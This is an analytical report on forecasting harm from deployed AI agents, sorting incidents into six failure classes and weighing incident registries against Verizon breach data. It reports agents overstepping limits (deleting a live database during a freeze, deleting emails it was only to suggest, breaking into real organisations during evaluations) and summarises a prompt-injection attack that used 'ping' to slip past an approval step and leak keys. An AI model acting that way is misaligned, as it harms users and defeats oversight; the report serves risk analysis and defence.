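# Forecasting which kinds of failure will cause most of the harm from deployed AI agents

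## What is being forecast

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose which tools to use and then act on what they return. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and gives as examples coding agents that run shell commands, browser agents that fill in web forms, and personal assistants that send and delete mail. Agents need separate treatment from chatbots because an agent with access to a mailbox can send a bad reply itself, whereas a person decides whether to send a chatbot's draft. Wang and colleagues describe a mail assistant, running on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

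A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, beyond producing text for a person to read. Companies now run such agents in their internal systems, code repositories, browsers and inboxes, and some failures there lead to lost money, data or privacy. The forecast is how much of the harm deployed agents cause in a given year will come from their own mistakes, and how much from each method of attacking them.

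Harm here means realized harm, a consequence that a real party suffered. Much of the published work on agent security demonstrates that attacks are possible, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels such demonstrations separately from events that hurt someone. A demonstration can make future harm more or less plausible, but it does not count as harm in this forecast.

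### The six failure classes

A failure class is a group of incidents with the same kind of trigger, meaning the thing that starts the incident.

- Unprompted harmful action: the agent does damage with no attacker involved. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of its customer SaaStr during a freeze on changes, as Wang and colleagues recount.
- Instruction hijacking: an attacker's text redirects the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to send secret keys to an outsider.
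- Access and configuration failure: an outsider uses an exposed interface, a missing login check, a leaked credential or an excessive permission. Within a week of OpenClaw's launch in January 2026, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and credentials, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.
- Software flaw: an attacker exploits a programming error in the software that runs or connects the agent. One such error in OpenClaw allowed an attacker to run code remotely after a single click.
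- Supply-chain compromise: a plugin, skill, package or tool server that the agent relies on is malicious, or someone has tampered with it. The postmark-mcp package went through 15 clean releases before its publisher added code that stole email, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) relates.
- Deliberate misuse: the person operating the agent directs it to do harm. The same paper cites a state-sponsored campaign in which coding agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of an espionage operation against roughly 30 targets.

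Two of the borders between categories need a decision. A malicious plugin may contain no harmful code, only a description worded to redirect any agent that reads it. Such a plugin belongs under supply-chain compromise because the bad component started the incident, even though the attack looks like instruction hijacking. The operator's intent separates deliberate misuse from everything else, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also uses it as the main distinction.

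### Trigger and enabling condition

Most real incidents fit more than one class. Kumar and colleagues sorted 451 records using a standard list of agent risks, and 350 of them needed more than one label. In the Claude Code attack, the product required human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running the network command "ping". The attacker used hidden text to tell the agent to read the keys and then ping an internet address that had the keys written into it. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker's server. One investigator could call this a hijacked agent and another could call it an agent with excessive permissions, and both would be right.

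A forecast of shares must count each loss only once, so the rule here is to classify each incident by its trigger and separately record any enabling conditions, which let the incident happen or make it worse. The Claude Code attack therefore counts as instruction hijacking, with "excessive permission" recorded as an enabling condition. *Who Owns This Agent?* treats hijacking in much the same way: the operator's account remains responsible for the session, while the outside attacker is the proximate cause.

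The rule for sorting cases into classes can determine which class ranks first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agent products and marks which long-established security principles each one violated. Every attack violated at least two. All eleven work through content that an attacker planted where the agent would read it, so sorting by trigger classifies them all as instruction hijacking. But six also violated the principle of least privilege, under which a component should have only the permissions its task requires. If an analyst instead filed every case with excessive permissions under access and configuration failure, that class would lead by six to five on the same evidence.

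Wang and colleagues use yet another rule, taking the cause closest to the agent's decision when a report names several. They attribute 21 of the 72 real-world harms in their collection to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent could take a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. Under the trigger rule, any of those cases without an attacker would count as an unprompted harmful action, with the missing limit as an enabling condition.

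Sorting by trigger has a cost. A company that wants to know which single repair would prevent the most damage would do better to rank enabling conditions, since narrower permissions would blunt attacks and accidents alike. And some triggers are hard to name. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents broke into three real organisations through weak passwords, services with no login and a common database flaw. Three of the six classes could claim that. Since no attacker set the agents on those organisations, the trigger rule makes it an unprompted harmful action, with the configuration error and the victims' weak defences as enabling conditions. (It would not enter the forecast in any case, because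 these agents were under evaluation and not in deployment.)

### The arithmetic of harm

Three quantities determine how much harm to expect from a class:

expected harm = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average loss per incident

Exposure is the amount of agent activity that could go wrong, counted in agents, runs or hours. A class's share is its expected harm divided by the total expected harm of all six classes.

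In an example with invented numbers, a million agent runs produce 90 incidents of one class of failure, which cost $10,000 each, and 10 incidents of another, which cost $500,000 each. The common class does $900,000 of harm and the rare one $5 million. The rare class therefore accounts for about 85% of the harm but only a tenth of the incidents. It would do more harm than the common class at any average loss above $90,000.

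Averages like this can depend heavily on one incident. Suppose that one of the ten rare incidents cost $4.1 million and the other nine cost $100,000 each. The average is still $500,000. Without the large loss, both classes would total $900,000, so that one incident would have determined which class ranked higher for the year.

Exposure differs between classes, so it does not cancel out of the shares and a forecaster has to account for it. Only agents that install third-party components can suffer a supply-chain compromise through one, and a prompt injection has little chance of reaching an agent that never reads outside content. Exposure also changes from year to year. If the number of browser agents grows tenfold while the number of coding agents doubles, last year's mix of incidents is a poor guide to next year's. Public records do not measure exposure. Kumar and colleagues warn that their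 registry has no count of deployed systems or agent runs, so it cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

Loss is hard to measure for a different reason, because much harm has no monetary value attached to it. *Owner-Harm* (2026) cites a March 2026 incident in which an agent at Meta made an unauthorised post to an internal forum and exposed operational data for two hours. Someone has to estimate the loss from that exposure before the case can enter the formula, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred.

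### Terms borrowed from security and forecasting

Several inputs to the forecast come from ordinary computer security. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which has one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. An entry means that someone found and published a flaw, but not necessarily that anyone has exploited it.

A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a flaw with evidence of use in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the company VulnCheck keep separate lists. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: it must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. A failed attack counts as active exploitation, even against a decoy machine set up to attract intruders, but publishing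 sample attack code does not. A KEV listing is therefore good evidence that attackers are interested in a flaw, but it does not show that anyone suffered a loss.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for Google's yearly count of zero-days.

The initial access vector is the first means by which an attacker gets into a victim's systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists exploited vulnerabilities as the initial access vector in 31% of breaches and abused credentials in 13%. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that, among breaches Verizon classes as system intrusions, the two tie at 39% each when the count includes their use after entry. The two comparisons cover different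 sets of breaches, but they are another example of a lead that depends on what the analyst counts.

A base rate is how often something happens in a comparable population, called the reference class. Verizon's 31% is a base rate for breaches with a known point of entry, excluding those that came from error or misuse. A forecaster who applied it to AI agents without noticing the exclusion would leave the agents' own mistakes out of the forecast.

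### Three rival answers

People who study agent failures disagree about which kind will cause the most harm. Some expect it to be familiar security failures, which the six classes list as access and configuration failures and software flaws. Others expect it to be attacks specific to agents, especially instruction hijacking, and a third group expects it to be the agents' own mistakes. Supply-chain compromise fits both of the first two positions, because it includes ordinary malicious code in packages as well as newer attacks in which a tool description redirects an agent. None of the three positions covers deliberate misuse, which could in principle cause more harm than any of the failures they emphasize.

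The argument that familiar failures will cause most of the harm starts from the fact that agents are software, installed in a hurry by people who make the usual errors. An audit of OpenClaw shortly after its launch, for example, found 512 vulnerabilities, on top of the leaking installations. Verizon's advice on AI-assisted attacks is "Refinement, not revolution", on the grounds that defenders have faced most of these challenges for a long time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sometimes leans further toward this camp than its evidence supports. It argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, using decades-old principles. Although these remedies are familiar, the attacks it analyses begin with planted text, so they count for the opposing camp under the trigger rule, which classifies an incident by what started it.

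Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, first published in April 2025, emphasizes attacks unique to agents. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, based it on its own findings, internal reviews and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates "novel" failures, which are unique to agents, from "existing" ones already seen in other AI systems.

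The revision of June 2026 added seven failure modes:

- compromised plugins, tool servers and other supply-chain components
- redirection of an agent's goal by instructions that look like part of its task
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- visual content that misleads agents operating a screen
- material planted early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and of similar plugin systems
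- disclosure of an agent's internal design

Each of the seven gives an attacker something to exploit. In a year of tests on deployed systems, the red team's most consistent success was getting past the step where a human approves the agent's action, and its most reliable entry point was instructions injected into outside content. This is good evidence that such attacks work on real products, but weaker evidence about harm, because the red team's success rate doesn't measure how often criminals attempt them. An exercise built around attacks is also unlikely to reveal accidents that happen without an attacker. Microsoft's reasons for the revision also include the OpenClaw vulnerabilities and leaked credentials, which people who expect familiar failures to cause most of the harm could equally cite. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes the general difficulty that the academic literature on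 the security of AI and AI agents is extensive, while documented operational incidents are relatively few.

Those who expect agents' own mistakes to cause most of the harm can cite the incidents collected by Wang and colleagues. Of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Prompt injection did account for 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products. In these figures, the kind of failure researchers demonstrated most often was rarely involved in actual harm.

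The figures, however, count incidents rather than losses. They also come from public reports, and an owner will notice an empty database at once but may never notice a copied key. Wang and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and they excluded cases with malicious owners. If an outsider gets in through an open port without the agent choosing any action, the case is not counted. So 62 out of 72 is strong evidence that prompt injection has not been the main source of publicly reported harm so far, but much weaker evidence against open ports, stolen credentials and unpatched software.

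## What the existing records of agent incidents show

Several research groups have catalogued agent failures, and a forecast can start by counting the cases in these catalogues. The Agent Incident Registry is the best suited to this because its labels separate real harm from demonstrations and attacks from accidents. Among its cases of real harm in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% were attacks and 42% were accidents. Deciding how far to trust this difference is harder than counting, because the way records get into a catalogue can by itself produce a difference this large.

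### How the registry works

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendor disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidate records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The curator merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

Each record needs a source the curator could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or the demonstrated weakness. The quotation shows that someone made the claim publicly, but some details may still be wrong. The counts exclude another 52 leads that had no retrievable source. Nobody has measured how consistently different people would label the records. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues disclose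 that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they looked for and how they labelled them.

Each record carries one label for how the event became public (its disclosure class) and another for whether a real party suffered a consequence.

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An attack, or attempted attack, that someone observed | 110 | 92 |
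| Safety failure | A failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A weakness in a shipped product that came out through disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | A test that researchers ran | 86 | 3 |

The two labels overlap almost completely. In-the-wild attacks and safety failures account for 179 of the 184 realized harms, and the 285 disclosures and demonstrations account for the other five. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that its discoverers reported, counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. In the five exceptions, the research itself reached real people or real secrets. In one demonstration, the code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

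Of all the records in the registry, 38% involve realized harm, but that percentage depends mostly on how many demonstrations security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many, it would have been lower even though agents were no safer.

### Attacks and accidents among the realized cases

The most relevant records for this forecast are those in which a generative AI system itself took the action. There are 336 of them, and 81 involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues do not publish the split of those 81 by disclosure class, so the following figures are a fresh calculation from the cells of a table in their appendix:

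- in-the-wild attacks or attempts: 44 cases (54%)
- failures with no adversary: 34 cases (42%)
- disclosures and demonstrations: 3 cases (4%)

With so few cases, the gap between attacks and accidents could be due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion from a small sample) for the share of cases with no adversary is about 32% to 53%. If attacks and accidents were equally common, a gap at least as wide as 44 to 34 would still appear about three times in ten. The records are therefore weak evidence that attacks are more common, even before considering how cases came to be included.

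The comparison is also uneven, because "no adversary" corresponds closely to one of the six failure classes, unprompted harmful action, while "in the wild" covers the other five. A single kind of attack would have to account for at least 35 of the 44 attacks to outnumber the accidents. This is possible, since Kumar and colleagues do not break the 44 down by method, but unprompted harmful action is the most likely of the six to rank first by number of cases.

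The share moves a good deal when the boundary of the population moves. The same kind of arithmetic on the other groups in the registry gives this:

| Records included | Realized cases | No adversary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative systems, agent acted | 81 | 34 | 42% |
| Generative systems, any role | 140 | 43 or 44 | 31% |
| Agent acted, physical machines included | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Whole registry | 184 | 87 | 47% |

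The jump to 62% comes entirely from 44 records of physical autonomous machines that do not run on generative AI and are outside the scope of this forecast. All 44 records describe safety failures, 43 of which caused harm.

The drop to 31% is a bigger problem. It comes from adding cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. A forecast across all six classes needs to count the first kind, because when someone exploits an exposed agent interface, that is an access and configuration failure even if the agent did nothing. The registry has 29 realized cases with the AI as target. Adding only those to the 81 puts the no-adversary share between 31% and 40%, depending on how many of the 29 were accidents, which the published tables don't show. For this forecast, that range is a better reading of the registry than 42%.

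### Why the counts are not rates

Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry's counts cannot serve as failure rates without a measure of exposure. In their data on autonomy, for example, the mix of record types makes fully autonomous systems look several times more dangerous than assistants, which act within a user's request. Among the 336 records, realized harm appears in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve realized harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems. Researchers have written up many weaknesses in assistants, which lowers the assistants' percentage. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry to give every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure classes, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45%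 for fully autonomous systems.

Selective publication can distort the split between attacks and accidents in the same way. The number of cases on record is the true number multiplied by the chance that a case becomes public:

recorded cases = true cases × probability of publication

Nobody has measured how likely attacks and accidents are to become public. If accidents are twice as likely to, because owners notice them more readily, then adjusting the recorded 44 attacks and 34 accidents gives a ratio of 88 to 34, and accidents make up 28% of the two. If attacks are twice as likely to, because a company can keep quiet about an accident that hurt only itself, the ratio is 44 to 68, and accidents make up 61%. A factor of two in either direction is not an extreme assumption, and it produces a wider range than the statistical interval does.

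The recorded incidents also differ greatly in scale. A malware campaign with many malicious files gets one record, however many downloads or victims it had, and so does one user's lost folder. Counting every record equally probably understates the harm from supply-chain compromise more than from any other class, because one bad component can reach everyone who installs it. The registry also lacks enough financial data to correct for this. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources gave a figure.

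The ratio of realized harms to demonstrations depends on which publishers are included. The largest source, an independent security-research site called Embrace the Red, supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding it raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources, which supply half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harms, raises the share to 40% (67 of 166). The balance between attacks and accidents is less sensitive to these exclusions because 67 of the 81 harms come from other sources, but no one has published the balance for those 67.

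### How other collections choose their cases

In the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 86% of realized harms involved no attacker, about twice the registry's 42%. Much of the difference probably comes from their inclusion rule, which admits only incidents in which the agent chose a harmful action and so excludes many break-ins. Three other collections from 2026 have inclusion rules that bias the result in different ways.

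The largest set of incidents comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how people and agents interact. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and ended with 695. They kept a case only if the system was an agent, an actual failure or harm occurred, and the failure arose between the agent and the people using or encountering it. The last condition would probably exclude a theft of keys from an exposed server, so the set favours agents' own mistakes over access failures and software flaws.

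They also count a broad range of systems as agents, including voice assistants, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), a person was involved at each step. Many of those cases concern text that someone read and believed, so they fall outside this report's definition of a deployed agent. The most common failure, found in 261 incidents, is an agent going beyond what the user had asked for. The second most common, found in 224, is information whose origin users could not tell.

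These categories group together incidents with different triggers. For example, "limited visibility" includes an agent that deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop, and an attack in which someone got into a trading agent's dashboard and had it send away cryptocurrency worth about $106,200. This grouping is useful to interface designers, because nobody could see what either agent was about to do. But a forecast by trigger has to count the two incidents separately, and the published counts do not make that possible.

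*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures. It includes only systems that plan and use tools, and only accounts that describe the mechanism of the failure. It excludes physical robots but includes demonstrated exploits against live products. Requiring technical detail favours instruction hijacking, because researchers who break into a product usually explain exactly how, while a company that has lost data often doesn't. Prompt injection that steals data is indeed among the most frequent mechanisms in the paper's main category.

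The paper's main result is that 52 of the 62 incidents (84%) belong to the layer of the individual agent, as opposed to groups of agents, human supervision or day-to-day operations. The paper acknowledges that its coding rule favours this layer. Each incident is assigned to the earliest layer that would have stopped it if working properly, and narrower permissions for the agent would have stopped many of them. The 84% therefore measures where a defence could have worked rather than what started the incidents, and 51 of the 62 involved more than one layer.

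The labeling also shows that the definition of an agent is unsettled. Telukunta and colleagues had one language model label the cases twice, with differently worded prompts, and then did the same with a model from another company. The second model's labels differed from the first's mostly on whether a system counted as an agent. The first author resolved these differences by hand, which increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

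A study of faults in agent software, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), is even further removed from harm. The researchers gathered 13,602 closed bug reports and merged code changes from 40 popular open-source projects. They classified only 385 of these by hand, 234 of them from frameworks for building agents. The causes are ordinary software engineering problems. Mismatched data formats account for 28.0%, changes in outside libraries for 21.9%, and bad credential settings for just 1.4%.

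The study supports the claim that agent software often breaks where components connect, though an attacker may or may not be able to exploit those breaks. Most of the faults appeared as crashes, failed installations or rejected data, and Shah and colleagues did not examine whether anyone outside the project suffered a loss. The first two figures therefore don't show that familiar failures cause most of the harm. The third, the low figure for credentials, is almost no evidence about access and configuration failures in use, because the study excluded reports that were not bugs in the project's code. Those included users' mistakes in setting up their own systems, such as leaving an agent's control panel open to the internet.

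None of the collections is close to complete, as two small checks by Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, in addition to the 695 already included. They also compared the entries with "agent" in the title in two repositories. One had 20 and the other had 16, but only six were in both.

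Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like that one. If the two lists were independent samples, the total number of such incidents would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, of which the lists together contain 30. But both lists rely on news coverage, so an incident on one is more likely to be on the other. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that no journalist heard of. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their 115 duplicates, which cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

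### What a report would need to contain

Better counting will not help much if the reports themselves cannot show what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes back from the event. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, the developer's standing instructions, or the code that connects the model to its tools
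- contextual factors, such as a vague task, excessive access, or a web page with hidden instructions
- cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly (the term does not imply a humanlike mind)

A single incident usually falls into more than one group. For example, a hijacked agent that leaks a customer's data may have read a malicious page, lacked a filter that would have caught the page, and failed to tell the page's instructions from the user's.

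To find out which factors were present, an investigator needs three kinds of information. The first is an activity log of all the agent's inputs and outputs, including the pages and messages it read and any reasoning it wrote. The second is documentation of the system, including its exact version and recent changes. The third is information about the tools, including what each one allowed the agent to do, its state before and after, and how the agent got access to it.

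Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include by default only a redacted log, the model and system version, non-sensitive settings and a basic description of the tools. Developers and the companies running the agents would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

Most of these items help assign an incident to one of the six classes. What the user typed separates deliberate misuse from the rest, and a plugin's identity and version can reveal a supply-chain compromise. The content the agent read separates instruction hijacking from an unprompted harmful action. If nobody saved that content, files deleted by a hijacked agent look the same as files deleted by an agent that made a mistake. Missing logs therefore tend to shift classifications toward "no adversary", which is another reason to be cautious about the 42%.

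Public records of agent incidents rarely include details of how the agent was set up or supervised. The registry's sources give no information about safeguards for 390 of its 487 records, and the agent's tool access is listed as unknown in all 487. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that neither of their repositories has information on how much autonomy an agent had, whether there was a human checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. Even for EchoLeak, the public advisories omit what an investigator would need to explain why the agent complied.

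Even complete logs would not always show why an agent acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. Logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If a theft is discovered three months later, there may be no log to examine.

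### Whether any reporting scheme collects it

As of early December 2026, no scheme reliably supplies this information. Several jurisdictions require incident reporting, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current rules do not ensure that companies report serious incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. The public learned of recent cases from outside researchers, government evaluators, AI companies that chose to disclose them, and firms that rogue agents had breached.

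The main test so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Californian officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future ones may not be. And according to GovAI, the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation even when a company reports. (The break-in would not count toward this forecast, since the agents were under evaluation.)

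Regulators have started to ask companies for more information. In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But questioning two companies does not produce a steady supply of comparable reports. At the end of that month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

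The debate has also centred on the developers of the most advanced models, though much of the exposure lies elsewhere. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many designed for finance and business operations. Responding to a new regulation in New York State, they argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. A reporting scheme built around a handful of developers could easily miss the sort of harm this forecast is about, such as an agent wiping a small firm's ledger.

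A confidential channel might persuade companies to share logs that they would never publish. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for sharing such logs in 2025, and they list unclear legal liability among the reasons organisations hold back. Aviation has long had a voluntary reporting scheme, run by NASA, but NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to identify a stable trend. An agent scheme would have the same limit unless the companies running agents also reported their total number of runs.

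## What data-breach reports say about causes

Records of agent incidents are thin, so forecasters have good reason to use data on ordinary breaches. The Agent Incident Registry holds 81 cases of real harm in which a generative agent acted. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual breach report covers more than 22,000 breaches. Verizon puts the sampling error for the full set at no more than 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 10 points either way for the registry's share of accidents. Agents also resemble the systems in those breaches, since they run on the same servers, log in with the same kinds of passwords and tokens, and attract many of the same criminals.

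Even with a small sampling error, breaches may not be representative of agent failures. If breach data omits a kind of harm that agents cause, a larger sample will omit it too. Breach reports can help a forecaster compare software flaws with access and configuration failures, but they contain little information about the other four failure classes.

### How Verizon builds its dataset

Almost a hundred contributors supply the cases. They include police forces, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers, according to Verizon, which adds investigations of its own. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon's team converts every record into the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), a free coding scheme that describes who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what damage followed. VERIS has seven kinds of action:

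- hacking: getting past security mechanisms to reach or harm a system
- malware: running malicious software on a device
- social: deceiving or pressuring people
- misuse: using entrusted access for a purpose the organisation did not intend
- error: doing something incorrectly or by accident, or failing to do it
- physical: theft, force or other threats that depend on being nearby
- environmental: floods, earthquakes and similar hazards

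One breach can involve several kinds of action. If a criminal phishes a password, logs in with it and installs ransomware, Verizon records a social action, a hacking action and a malware action. Hacking appears in 64% of the 2026 breaches, malware in 63% and social actions in 21%, so these figures can't be used as shares in a forecast that counts each loss once. Verizon also sorts cases into patterns, such as "system intrusion" for complex attacks that combine hacking and malware. The five largest patterns add up to about 99% of breaches, so they come much closer to dividing breaches by type.

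Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have received data. The 2026 edition covers 31,861 incidents and 22,625 breaches, and most of its percentages describe breaches. By these definitions, the deletion of SaaStr's live database by Replit's agent was an incident but not a breach, because it made the data unavailable without disclosing any to an outsider.

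Using the incident figures instead doesn't solve the problem. Verizon lists 1,757 incidents under "Miscellaneous Errors", and 1,750 of them disclosed data, so only seven involved an employee's mistake that did some other kind of damage. Organisations must accidentally destroy data or break systems far more often than seven times a year, so the contributors evidently don't hear about most of these accidents or don't pass them on. Verizon also leaves out harm to individuals that is unconnected to an organisation's loss, so it would not count an AI assistant deleting its owner's photographs.

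The percentages aren't probabilities either. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that ransomware's presence in 48% of breaches doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it. An attack is counted only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a contributor receives enough detail about it. Like the agent registry, the dataset describes the mix of recorded cases and doesn't measure exposure.

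### How attackers got in

In Verizon's chart of initial access vectors, exploited vulnerabilities account for 31% of breaches, phishing for 16%, credential abuse for 13% and pretexting for 6%. These add up to 66%, so at least a third of the breaches began in some other way or in a way the records do not identify.

With error and misuse excluded, the chart covers 20,023 of the 22,625 breaches, and a version showing the trend over several years covers 19,905. On either count, the 31% comes to about 6,200 breaches, or 27% of the full set. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), omits this exclusion and describes the figure as 31% of all breaches. The difference between 27% and 31% is small this year because the dataset contains few errors. In Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), the same chart covered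 only 6,963 of more than 10,000 breaches, so a 31% share would have been about 20% of all breaches.

Credential abuse fell from 22% in Verizon's 2025 edition to 13% in 2026, but about three of those nine points came from a change in the categories. In 2026 Verizon added pretexting, which means deceiving someone through a live exchange, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who needs a password reset. Phishing means sending a message and waiting for the victim to act on it. Some breaches that involve both pretexting and a stolen password are now counted under pretexting instead of credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have been at 16% without the new category.

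The chart also shows only the first step of each breach. When Verizon counts credential abuse at any stage, it ranks first, appearing in 39% of breaches.

For agents, the count at any stage is arguably the better guide. Many agents run inside a company's network, so an attacker may reach one only after getting in by another route. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access gateway, finds an agent's access token on a server and uses it to copy customer records. That breach would appear in Verizon's chart under exploited vulnerabilities. Among the six failure classes, it belongs under access and configuration failure, because the attacker used a leaked credential and the flaw was not in software that runs or connects the agent. A forecaster who applied the 31% to agents would therefore overstate the role of software flaws.

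The mix of causes also varies by region and industry. Credential abuse was the first step in 6% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and in 25% in Asia and the Pacific, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). The share that began with an exploited vulnerability ranged from 20% in healthcare to 42% in retail. Even if ordinary breaches are the right reference class for agents, the forecast could change substantially depending on which breaches are used.

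### Why the share of errors fell

On the cover of the 2026 edition, Miscellaneous Errors fall from 25% of breaches in 2024 to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Judging by the breach counts, this probably doesn't mean that employees became much more careful. The 2024 edition covered 10,626 breaches, according to the SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), and the 2025 edition covered 12,195, according to Verizon's *2025 DBIR Healthcare Snapshot* (2025).

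| Edition | Error breaches | All other breaches | Share from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,671 | 7,955 | 25% |
| 2025 | about 1,460 | about 10,730 | 12% |
| 2026 | 1,750 | 20,875 | 8% |

Between the last two editions, the number of error breaches rose by about a fifth, but their share of all breaches fell by a third. Over the whole period the number fell, but most of the drop in share came from growth in other kinds of breaches. If Verizon had recorded 2,671 error breaches again in 2026, they would have made up 11% of the total.

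Much of that growth reflects how Verizon collects cases. For the 2026 edition, it gathered far more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. Some of what ransomware groups publish is unreliable because they repost old breaches and invent new ones to look more successful. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

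The earlier high figure also depended on who was contributing data. Verizon's *Summary of Findings* (2024) explains that errors jumped in the 2024 edition after several bodies that receive mandatory breach notifications joined. Verizon took the jump as confirmation that news coverage and the caseloads of incident-response firms had made errors look rarer than they are. A company is more likely to hire investigators after a ransomware attack than after emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong customer.

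The small-business figures are the clearest example of how the choice of sources affects the results. The 2026 edition includes 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. Three patterns of attack account for 100% of them, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and outsiders were responsible for 100%. Small firms obviously send files to the wrong people too, but the sources that supply most of the small-business cases don't record those mistakes.

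Reporting rules probably also affect how many recorded breaches are caused by error. Computer Weekly reports that errors caused 14% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which is about 850 cases. The region had about a quarter of all breaches in the dataset but nearly half of those caused by error. European data-protection law requires organisations to report many accidental disclosures, which would explain part of the difference.

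Definitions can also put the same mistake in different categories. A database left open to the internet counts as a misconfiguration, and therefore an error, if a security researcher finds it. If a criminal finds it first and steals the data, the case may appear under hacking instead, as Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* (2024) points out.

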